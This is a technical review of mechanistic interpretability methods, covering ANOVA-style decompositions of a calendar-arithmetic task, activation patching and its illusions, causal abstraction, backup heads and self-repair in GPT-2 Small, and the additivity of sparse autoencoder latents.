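The BC and CA terms were also strongly organised by their own differences, C − B and A − C. This order doesn't require the model to calculate an interval. In one set of control prompts, the model only had to name the month after C, and in another it had to repeat the second month in a list. With these prompts, the three pairwise terms could still have high mode fractions, though they made up only a small share of the variation. The three-way term stayed close to zero on both measures. Arora and colleagues conclude that pairwise order can arise just because months occur together in a prompt.

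### Removing and keeping the terms

The necessity test subtracted one term from the last token's activation at a single layer and let the model continue. Removing the AB term lowered accuracy most around layers 15–17. Removing the three-way term lowered accuracy sharply from about layer 18 on. Removing BC or CA hardly changed accuracy at any layer, despite their orderly geometry.

The sufficiency test replaced the activation with its mean over all prompts plus one interaction term. Keeping the AB term preserved accuracy until about layer 17, and the three-way term preserved it in later layers. With only the BC or CA term, accuracy dropped sharply from around layers 14–15.

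These results need a baseline because the edit affects only the last token. The activations at the positions of the three months remain intact, so later attention heads can read the months again and redo the calculation. Arora and colleagues measured this recovery by keeping only the mean. Before layer 17, adding the three-way term to the mean made little difference, so any remaining accuracy came from recomputation.

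Predictably, the three-way term mattered in late layers. After the last layer, the model's scores depend only on the last token's activation, through a normalisation step and a linear map. Since no lower-order term can contain D, a model that answers well almost has to have a three-way term by then. The result for AB is more informative because the model could have reached the same answer by calculating the interval from A to C and adding it to B. In that case, the CA term should have mattered.

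Size may confound this comparison, as it may in the ablations of attention heads. At layer 15, in one set of prompts, the AB vectors had an average length of about 3.3, compared with 1.7 for CA and 1.2 for BC. These averages exclude pairs of identical months, which have much longer vectors and are also left out of the main analysis. A stricter control would remove a random vector of the same length as the AB vector.

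In later layers, keeping only the mean and the three-way term made the model more accurate. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other interaction terms may interfere with the answer. But the edit also removes the single-factor terms, so the interference could come from those. For example, a tendency to name the month after C regardless of the interval would be part of C's own term, which the edit removes. The edit is not a practical way to improve the model, because calculating the three-way term requires activations from every combination of months.

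### Changing the interval

To test whether the AB vectors control the answer, Arora and colleagues averaged them for each interval, then added the difference between two of these averages to the activation. For example, changing the interval from 2 months to 6 should change the answer to the January–March–May prompt from July to November. The edit worked best at layers 15–17. Around layers 17–18 it lost much of its effect, and the corresponding edit to the three-way term, which changes D directly, started to work. Damage from removing a long vector would not explain a shift to a particular month.

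The vectors used in this test equal the difference between the model's average activations for the two intervals, so a researcher could have found them without the ANOVA. But the decomposition explains why they contain no effect of A, B or C alone.

The interval also transferred between subjects. Arora and colleagues took AB vectors from prompts about hours, such as 1 o'clock to 3 o'clock, and substituted them for the corresponding vectors for months. This restored accuracy that the model had lost when they removed the original term. Steering with intervals from the other subject also worked. But the transfer was uneven. Vectors from hours improved on the unmodified model's accuracy for months, while vectors from months lowered its accuracy for hours.

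Three-way terms transferred much less reliably. They transferred better after Arora and colleagues rotated one subject's vectors to line up with the other's, using 70% of the prompt variations to find the rotation and the other 30% to test it. Three-way terms may transfer less reliably because they already promote particular answer words, which differ between months and hours, while the AB term encodes a more abstract interval.

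Another experiment showed that the three-way term depends on the earlier AB term. Arora and colleagues removed the AB term at layer 15, let the model continue running, and decomposed its activations again at every later layer. The three-way term no longer grew or became organised by D at layer 18. Some of its organisation returned in later layers, but it remained much smaller than normal.

They repeated the study on seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and added weekdays and musical notes. AB always mattered at an earlier depth than ABC, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. Every problem involved three items from one repeating cycle and had a definite arithmetic answer, so the results may not extend to looser relations between words.

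### Activations that the model never produces

Interventions often create activations that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this is unavoidable in some simple settings if one patches enough examples. Suppose that all natural activations of some class lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (0.9, 0.1), with the second coordinate of another, (0.1, 0.9), gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle because its length is 1.27.

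An unnatural activation may be harmless if it differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. It is misleading when it triggers a pathway that is normally inactive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also draws this distinction. In the calendar study, the model performed better with an artificial activation, the mean plus the three-way term, so good performance after an edit doesn't guarantee that the activation was natural.

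Methods for detecting misleading edits are difficult to check because researchers rarely know the true mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by slightly modifying a pretrained model to add pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the model's normal computation stays the same. If an intervention works through one of these pathways, researchers know its result is misleading and can score a detector on whether it flags that result.

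### Compensation by the rest of the network

Removing a component also changes what the components after it do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. If removing a head has little effect, the head may therefore be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for it. Removing the head and those later components together can help separate these explanations.

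Hu and colleagues compare this with research on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption happens because the sudden silence disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. A large effect can therefore also be misleading, because it may reflect the disturbance to other parts of the system rather than the loss of what the region normally contributes.

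### Patches that act through dormant pathways

Patching a single direction in an activation can mislead in a way that patching a whole component doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

Unit h₁ varies with the input but is causally disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output.

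Suppose the current input is 1 and we patch in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two activations differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch adds half of this difference to each unit, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, just as if we had patched h₃. The direction passes a control test perfectly, although neither of its units contributes to the output in normal operation.

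Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced the signal about the names' positions to heads in layers 7 and 8 and found that the layer 8 MLP contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP, as well as the residual stream after layer 8, for a direction that would change the answer when patched. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have a chosen effect on the output.

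The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the incorrect name scored higher on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
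| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, but the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. An MLP of this size has many disconnected directions because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on anything later.

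Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such effects are simply facts about distributed representations, and well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. They also argue that the check in the table can reject a good direction. In the toy network, for example, h₃ itself keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected part.

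That figure depends on how one patches the remaining part. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. Ordinary patching along a direction requires rescaling it to a length of 1, which restores the full effect for both h₃ and the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The check therefore doesn't single out the misleading direction in the toy network under either calculation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction take the role of h₃.

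Wu and colleagues also object that finding a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding no structure. They report changing about 85% in one of their own studies. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much of the gap in scores a component closes, because several components usually share a signal. Three components that each closed half the gap would together change the answer, though none would alone.

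The comparison with the whole MLP is better evidence than the toy network. When the entire MLP takes the values it would have for the other sentence, the model does not move toward the other answer. The MLP therefore doesn't produce the learned direction's effect in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could instead contain two real signals that cancel out, but they find this implausible because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in many layers.

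*Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, also has a larger effect than the whole-state patch. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that a dormant pathway is involved. The effect may be larger partly because the search selects directions for the size of their effect. The size of the edit doesn't reveal a dormant pathway either, because patching along one direction never changes the activation by more than patching all of it.

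The calendar study is less vulnerable to this problem because Arora and colleagues calculated their steering vectors from averages of natural activations and did not train them to change the output.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

To test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, such as "find the interval, then add it to the third month", researchers can use causal abstraction. They map parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and patch those parts from one input into another. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network's output then matches what the algorithm would give after the same change.

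The mapping is usually linear, as in DAS, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network can be mapped perfectly to every algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activation. Roughly, the first lets the mapping identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and the second lets it use an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Like a flexible probe, the mapping can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

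Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. With nonlinear mappings, they reached 100% accuracy on the problem about names in language models with random weights. They also found successful mappings for the smallest trained Pythia models. Neither group of models can solve the problem. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, so it seems we can learn something about the network from the complexity of the required mapping, even when we can't from the accuracy.

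Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but it also rules out any algorithm whose variables the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as part of a broader question about which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It notes that small recurrent networks can use nonlinear codes, but nobody had yet found a causal variable encoded nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for language models. Researchers should also test any mapping they use on an untrained network, where a high score would show that the mapping is too flexible.

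### Showing that a structure matters and showing what it does

An intervention can show that a structure matters to a behaviour without showing what the structure contributes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, this is evidence of the change's effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that researchers have found the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new attempts to get around refusal.

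Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. If removing a head makes a model fail at the calendar problem, that head might calculate the interval, copy the third month (C) to the last position, or keep the activation within a range that later layers can handle. Removing it would lower accuracy in all three cases, but the effects on other tasks would differ. If the head only calculates the interval, the model should still be able to name the month after C. If it copies C, the model should fail at that too. If it keeps the activation within range, the model should also do worse on texts unrelated to months.

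Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting where and when the effects of a change should appear and what should stay the same. Arora and colleagues' results fit a fairly specific role for the AB term, which is to carry an interval that later layers add to C. If the term has this role, changing the interval by four months should move the answer by four months, an interval between hours should be able to replace one between months, and the three-way term should fail to form without the AB term.

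How the model performs the addition is less clear. Arora and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who gave the same model an explicit interval and traced the addition to a small set of MLP neurons at layer 18. The three-way term in the calendar problem appears at the same layer, but Arora and colleagues did not examine individual neurons. Removing those neurons while the model infers an interval would test whether they also produce the three-way term.

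## When removing two parts differs from the sum of removing each

Two components interact causally when the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there. To measure this, researchers run a model intact, without component A, without component B, and without both. Let Y be the output, for example the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's. The cost of a removal is the fall in Y. The joint-ablation residual is the cost of removing both components minus the two separate costs, which simplifies to

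residual = Y(without A) + Y(without B) − Y(without both) − Y(intact).

This is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed.

For example, suppose that one head writes a·u to the residual stream and another writes b·v, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The stream holds x = a·u + b·v. If a later layer computes (u·x)(v·x), its output is ab. With a = b = 1, the output is 1. Removing the first head sets a to 0, which lowers the output by 1. Removing the second head, or both heads, also lowers it by 1. The residual, which is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the separate effects, is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This interaction comes entirely from the later multiplication, because x is just the sum of what the two heads write.

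### Backup, serial dependence and independence

If both components help the model, the residual distinguishes three simple relations between them. In the table, a and b are again 1 when the corresponding component is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Relation | Output | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of both | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: either component is enough | max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
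| Serial dependence: B passes on what A supplies | ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Independence: each adds its own share | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both backup and serial dependence in GPT-2 Small. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the scores of valid endings relative to invalid ones by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered them by 0.517. Removing both lowered them by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two MLPs partly back each other up. For the MLPs in layers 0 and 1, removing both lowered the scores by 0.286 less than the sum, as expected if the later MLP relies on the earlier one.

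The residual's sign is harder to interpret when one of the components is harmful. In the problem about Mary and John, where the model should name the person who appears only once, a few heads push the model toward the wrong name. Removing one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), raises the correct name's lead by 1.25. If an earlier head, L8H6, has already been removed, removing L10H7 raises the lead by only 0.62. The residual is about +0.63, but neither head is a backup for the other. L10H7's harmful effect depends partly on L8H6's output, and the residual is positive only because the effect that shrinks is harmful.

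Groups of heads can also interact. Earlier work had identified a circuit for this task made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 and that removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, about 2.5 less than the sum of the two separate effects. The heads outside the circuit therefore help while the circuit is intact, but once it is gone, removing them raises the lead by about 1.1.

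### Self-repair

Self-repair is a change in the remaining components that makes up for part of a removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in GPT-2 Small on the same problem about names. Three heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the correct name to the output. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29.

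Earlier researchers had listed eight backup heads for this task. When Gong and colleagues removed these eight along with the three name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. The residual is therefore about 90% of that sum, and measuring heads one at a time misses nearly half of their combined effect.

Each head also has a direct contribution to the lead, which leaves out any effect that passes through later components. The direct contributions of the three groups show where the repair came from:

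| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight listed backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The listed backups compensated for 1.11 of the loss and other heads for 1.16, so the backups explain only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from heads that normally work against the correct name. Using a different removal method, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head L10H7 switches from harming the answer to helping it when the name movers are removed.

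Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response matters. They removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups couldn't compensate. The lead fell by a further 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across four sets of prompts. Holding eight random heads fixed in the same way lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The backups seem to matter more than random heads, but the spread is too wide to be sure.

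A perfect backup can be impossible to find in the intact model. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are not, and let the output be q + (1 − q)b, where b is the activity of a backup. While q = 1, changing b has no effect on the output, so neither ablating the backup nor taking the gradient with respect to b distinguishes it from an irrelevant component. Removing the name movers sets q to 0, and the output then equals b.

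*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures the size of each head's effect with the name movers present and with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ordinary ablation. Four of the top eight heads were listed backups. To test whether similar damage would produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in their effect on the output. When these sets were removed instead of the name movers, backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time.

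Some of this success comes from how the original researchers labelled the backups. They chose them by their effects after removing the name movers, which is close to what the new method measures. Gong and colleagues therefore tested the method on a second set of five backups, labelled from the intact model alone, and it did at least as well (98%). Removing a vector also changes the normalisation of the stream, which rescales every later head's input. This doesn't explain most of the backups' growth, because about 80% of it remained when Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors fixed.

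The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Growth correlated positively with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

### Natural and pure indirect effects

Interactions also affect the usual scores for single components. Activation patching between an original prompt a and a changed prompt a′ can go in either direction, which gives two different effects for a component M:

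- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Here Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the original prompt when M is set to its value on the changed prompt. The NIE measures how much of the behaviour is lost when only M changes, and the PIE measures how much returns when only M is restored. Terminology varies, and Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what is called the PIE here. Studies that rank components usually report the NIE.

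Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two differ by an interaction:

NIE = PIE + INT.

Subtracting the second definition from the first gives INT = Y(a) + Y(a′) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)).

INT is the interaction contrast between M and its bypass, which is everything the residual stream carries around M. In the example with output ab, if both heads write 0 on the changed prompt, the first head has a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1, so its NIE of 1 comes entirely from the interaction.

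The size of INT depends on how far the two prompts move the activations and on how curved the rest of the network is. If δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and its bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

INT is therefore zero if the rest of the network is affine in that region, meaning linear apart from a constant. It also tends to be small when the prompts are nearly the same. In GPT-2 Small, the NIE and PIE rankings of heads correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word. For the problem about names, the correlation was 0.919 when the changed prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15.

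INT reverses the sign of a head's score when it opposes the PIE and is larger. This happened to L9H6, as the averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts show:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | copies the correct name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
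| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

L9H6 ranks as the second most helpful of the 144 heads by PIE but 142nd by NIE, which makes it seem harmful. PIE excludes the interaction, but it can still misrepresent a head's importance. It makes L5H5 look useless because the changed prompt has no repeated name for the head to detect. These measures are also averages, and the effects vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its average.

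A negative INT suggests that something else can do a head's work, but it doesn't identify what. Four of the listed backups behave much like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers by substituting activations from the changed prompt, the effects of three of these backups hardly changed, with residuals of at most 0.02. Another backup, L10H2, had an INT close to zero (−0.07), but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Identifying which heads back each other up therefore requires removing them together.

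### Searching for circuits while allowing for interactions

Philosophers of causation discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the simple test of removing her throw, it didn't matter. The standard remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, so that the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

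Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this remedy to language models. When they patch a set of components, they also hold some later components, called witnesses, at their original values. On the names problem in GPT-2 Small, adding witnesses raised the name movers' NIE from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' NIE from 0.74 to 0.60.

Holding components fixed as witnesses can also block another component's real effect. Head L8H6 helps mainly by changing what later heads attend to, so it would seem useless if all the later heads were held fixed. Researchers usually don't know in advance which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over random choices of witnesses.

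Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers built a search procedure, JuntaLearner. It gives every head an inclusion score, draws sets of heads according to these scores, and patches each set. It then raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large so that joint effects can appear, then shrink during the search to separate the heads that matter from the rest.

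JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One measure was how much removing a circuit damaged its task, and another subtracted the average damage to other tasks. On both, JuntaLearner did better than gradient-based approximations to patching and at least as well as exact patching of single heads. On every model, searching with shrinking sets of heads also worked better than searching with single heads throughout. This is evidence that joint effects are useful for finding circuits, but the method only ranks heads and does not identify which of them interact.

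### How well the effects of SAE latents add up

An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding latents, but their effects on the model's behaviour need not add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far they fall short of doing so. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They recorded the model's behaviour g(S) for each set S of latents kept, and fitted a model with one effect per latent:

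g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ_{i∈S} θᵢ.

The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in g that the best such fit leaves unexplained. SAR₂ is the share that remains after adding a term for every pair of latents, and so on. The main theorem says that if each latent stays in with probability p, independently of the others, then

SAR_r = (1/V) Σ_{|B|>r} [p(1 − p)]^|B| (E[Δ_B g])².

Here V is the variance of g, the sum covers all sets B of more than r latents, and Δ_B g is the interaction contrast for B. E averages over which of the other latents are present. This is the functional ANOVA again, with each latent's presence or absence as a factor.

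For two latents whose joint effect is the product ab, the contrast is 1. With p = ½, the variance is 3/16 and the interaction accounts for 1/16, so SAR₁ is 1/3. The other two thirds of the variance counts as additive, even though the effect is a pure product. With p = 0.9, SAR₁ is about 0.05. SAR values must therefore be reported with the probability used, which was ½ in the main experiments.

The median SAR₁ was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though it was often small. On a grammar task in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022, so individual effects explained about 98% of the variance. In the 18 main settings, the fitted individual effects predicted the ranking of unseen subsets of latents almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairwise effects raised the correlation to 0.996.

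Interactions mattered much more in a steering experiment that added combinations of 16 published directions to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on 1,400 exam questions. The effects of single directions poorly predicted the effects of combinations, leaving 64% of the variance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ is zero if the rest of the network is affine over the tested activations, so a non-zero value shows that it isn't affine there. A non-zero value doesn't identify which latents interact or show that the interaction has any meaning. It may also depend on activations that the model never normally produces, because there may be no ordinary prompt for which half of these latents are absent and everything else is the same. Removing only half of each latent's contribution lowered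 SAR₁ and improved the ranking by individual effects in eight of nine settings, as expected if the network is closer to affine over smaller edits.

Some non-additivity would appear with any choice of directions, so Ma and colleagues compared the latents with random rotations. Each rotation replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same sum. SAR₁ was lower for the latents in all 18 comparisons, for example 0.022 against 0.120 on the grammar task in Mistral-7B. The latents' effects are therefore closer to additive than those of the random mixtures.

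The control is good but imperfect, because removing a latent sets its contribution to zero, whereas removing a mixture can make some latents' contributions negative or larger than they were. With 16 latents and random rotations, about a third of the resulting contributions should fall outside the range from zero to the original value. Some of the difference may therefore come from the rotated edits producing less natural activations.

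### The scale of the output

Whether two parts seem to back each other up can depend on how one scores the output. Suppose that two heads each add 2 to the log odds of the correct answer, that everything else contributes −1, and that the model answers correctly whenever the log odds are positive:

| Output | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
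| Probability | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The heads' effects add up in the log odds, and neither head changes when the other is gone, even though they look like perfect backups when judged by accuracy. The studies of heads described here mostly use differences between logits, the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities, which is sensible because the heads' direct contributions add up on that scale, apart from normalisation. Multiplying the output by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change SAR, but switching from logits to probabilities can. A crossover, in which removing a component helps in one state and hurts in another on the same prompt, remains an interaction on any order-preserving scale.

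### The value that replaces a component

The residual also depends on what replaces the removed part, just as a Harsanyi interaction depends on the masking value. In the example with output ab, replacing each head's value with 0.5 instead of 0 changes the residual from −1 to −0.25. Results from real networks can be less sensitive to this choice. For the two MLPs that partly back each other up, the residual was 0.216 when researchers substituted average outputs and 0.194 with outputs from a changed prompt. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups also worked about equally well with four kinds of replacement.

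Setting a component to zero and patching it from another prompt measure different things. If a head contributes 5 to a score on one prompt and 4 on another, zeroing it on the first prompt lowers the score by 5, while patching in its output from the second lowers the score by only 1. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs cases in which patching any single component reverses the model's decision but removing any single component does not. The components' contributions in these cases simply add up, so this pattern, which researchers often attribute to self-repair, can occur without any repair.

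The same work tests how well an additive model predicts the effects of removing parts from small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 combinations of removed parts, predictions were less accurate when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 combinations suggested a clear threshold of interaction below which the additive model was reliable, but the threshold did not hold in the other 25. In a follow-up on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) found a non-zero interaction in three of five versions of the problem about names.

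### The cost of higher orders

Testing only pairs can miss interactions among three or more components. Suppose the output is max(a, b, c), where each component is 1 when present and 0 when removed. Removing any one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, so every pairwise residual is zero, but removing all three lowers the output by 1. In general, the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more of them. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all.

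Researchers can avoid most of this work by measuring only how each head's effect changes when a chosen group of heads is removed. With the name movers as that group, Gong and colleagues need only 283 runs over their prompts to score the other 141 heads. The change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the name movers, including higher-order ones. But researchers must know in advance which heads to remove, and positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum.

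Ma and colleagues avoid this choice by fitting a model to random subsets. Their pairwise model has 137 coefficients for 16 latents, and they fitted it to 256 of the 65,536 possible subsets. Increasing the number of subsets from 224 to 256 still changed the estimated SAR₂ by about 21%. But with either number, including pairs improved the ranking in all 18 settings. We can therefore be more confident that pairs matter than about how much variation remains for interactions of three or more latents.

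## Which of these claims imply which others

Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for another. Small artificial networks show this because we can calculate every quantity in them exactly. In the examples below, the network has two hidden units, and its inputs a and b are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### Small networks that separate the claims

Suppose one unit stores a and the other stores b. Changing a shifts the activation by the same vector whatever b is, so the representation is additive. The two units still carry 1 bit of synergy about the exclusive-or of a and b, because neither unit alone reveals anything about it. This is true even if no part of the network calculates the exclusive-or, since the researcher chooses the target.

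Suppose both units store the conjunction ab, which is 1 only when a and b are both 1. Each unit has an interaction contrast of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the representation is non-additive. Each unit carries 0.81 bits about the conjunction. The pair also carries 0.81 bits, so all the information is redundant and the synergy is zero.

Non-additivity doesn't imply learning either. An untrained unit that happens to compute max(0, a + b − 1) gives the same values as the conjunction. Random weights often make a unit non-additive. Suppose a unit computes max(0, wa + vb), where the random weights w and v are each equally likely to be positive or negative. The contrast is zero if the weights have the same sign and nonzero if their signs differ. For example, w = 2 and v = −1 give a contrast of 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. Half of such units are therefore non-additive before training.

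A network can use non-additive units to produce an additive output. Suppose one unit stores "a and b", another stores "a or b", and the output is their sum. The output equals the number of inputs that are 1, which is a + b. It is additive because the two units' interaction contrasts, 1 and −1, cancel.

A single linear feature can drive behaviour without any interaction. If two units store a and b and the output is twice the first unit, changing that unit from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 2. The units have no synergy about the output, because the first unit alone determines it, but they still have 1 bit of synergy about the exclusive-or of a and b. That synergy remains if we set the first unit's outgoing weight to zero, even though changing either unit then has no effect. A unit can also control the output without carrying information about it on its own. When the output is the exclusive-or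 of the two units, flipping either one always flips the output, though neither unit's value alone helps to predict it.

### Meaning without use

In the calendar study, two of the pairwise terms closely followed the differences between months, but removing them hardly changed the model's accuracy. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar possibility in the brain. Activity may spill over from an area that guides a decision into one that plays no part in it. The second area then carries information about both the stimulus and the behaviour, but the brain does not use that information.

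Pohl and colleagues also distinguish several ways in which a response r can correspond to a feature s. Writing n for other features, they define:

- sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s): how much of the feature the response reveals
- specificity, I(s;r)/H(r): how much of the response's variation the feature explains
- invariance, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s): how little the other features affect the response once s is known

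The pair of units that store a and b has a sensitivity to a of 1, because a probe can read a from it perfectly. Its specificity to a is only ½, and its invariance to b is 0. A unit that stores the conjunction has a sensitivity to a of 0.31 and a specificity to a of 0.38, but both are 1 for the conjunction. A successful probe for a is therefore weak evidence that a is what the structure represents. Pohl and colleagues treat use as a separate, causal property, which none of these three quantities can establish.

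### Joint statistics without a joint mechanism

Researchers who study complex systems distinguish a system's mechanism from its statistical behaviour. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano et al., 2022) shows that a mechanism with only pairwise effects can produce dependence that the pairs don't account for. In its example, three spins can each be +1 or −1, and every pair is coupled so that opposite values are more likely, but at most two of the three pairs can have opposite values at once.

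If the coupling is very strong, the spins are almost never all equal, and the other six states are equally likely. The total dependence among the three spins is then 3 − log₂ 6 = 0.415 bits. The mutual information in each pair is 0.082 bits, or 0.245 bits for all three pairs. The O-information is 0.245 − 0.415 = −0.170 bits, so synergy dominates even though no part of the mechanism involves three spins.

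Even "dependence beyond pairs" has more than one meaning. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines the order of dependence by the terms needed to write the logarithm of each state's probability. In equilibrium, that logarithm is proportional to the system's energy, apart from an added constant. An energy with only pairwise terms then implies only pairwise dependence in this sense, so the three spins have no third-order dependence despite their synergy. The implication can fail outside equilibrium.

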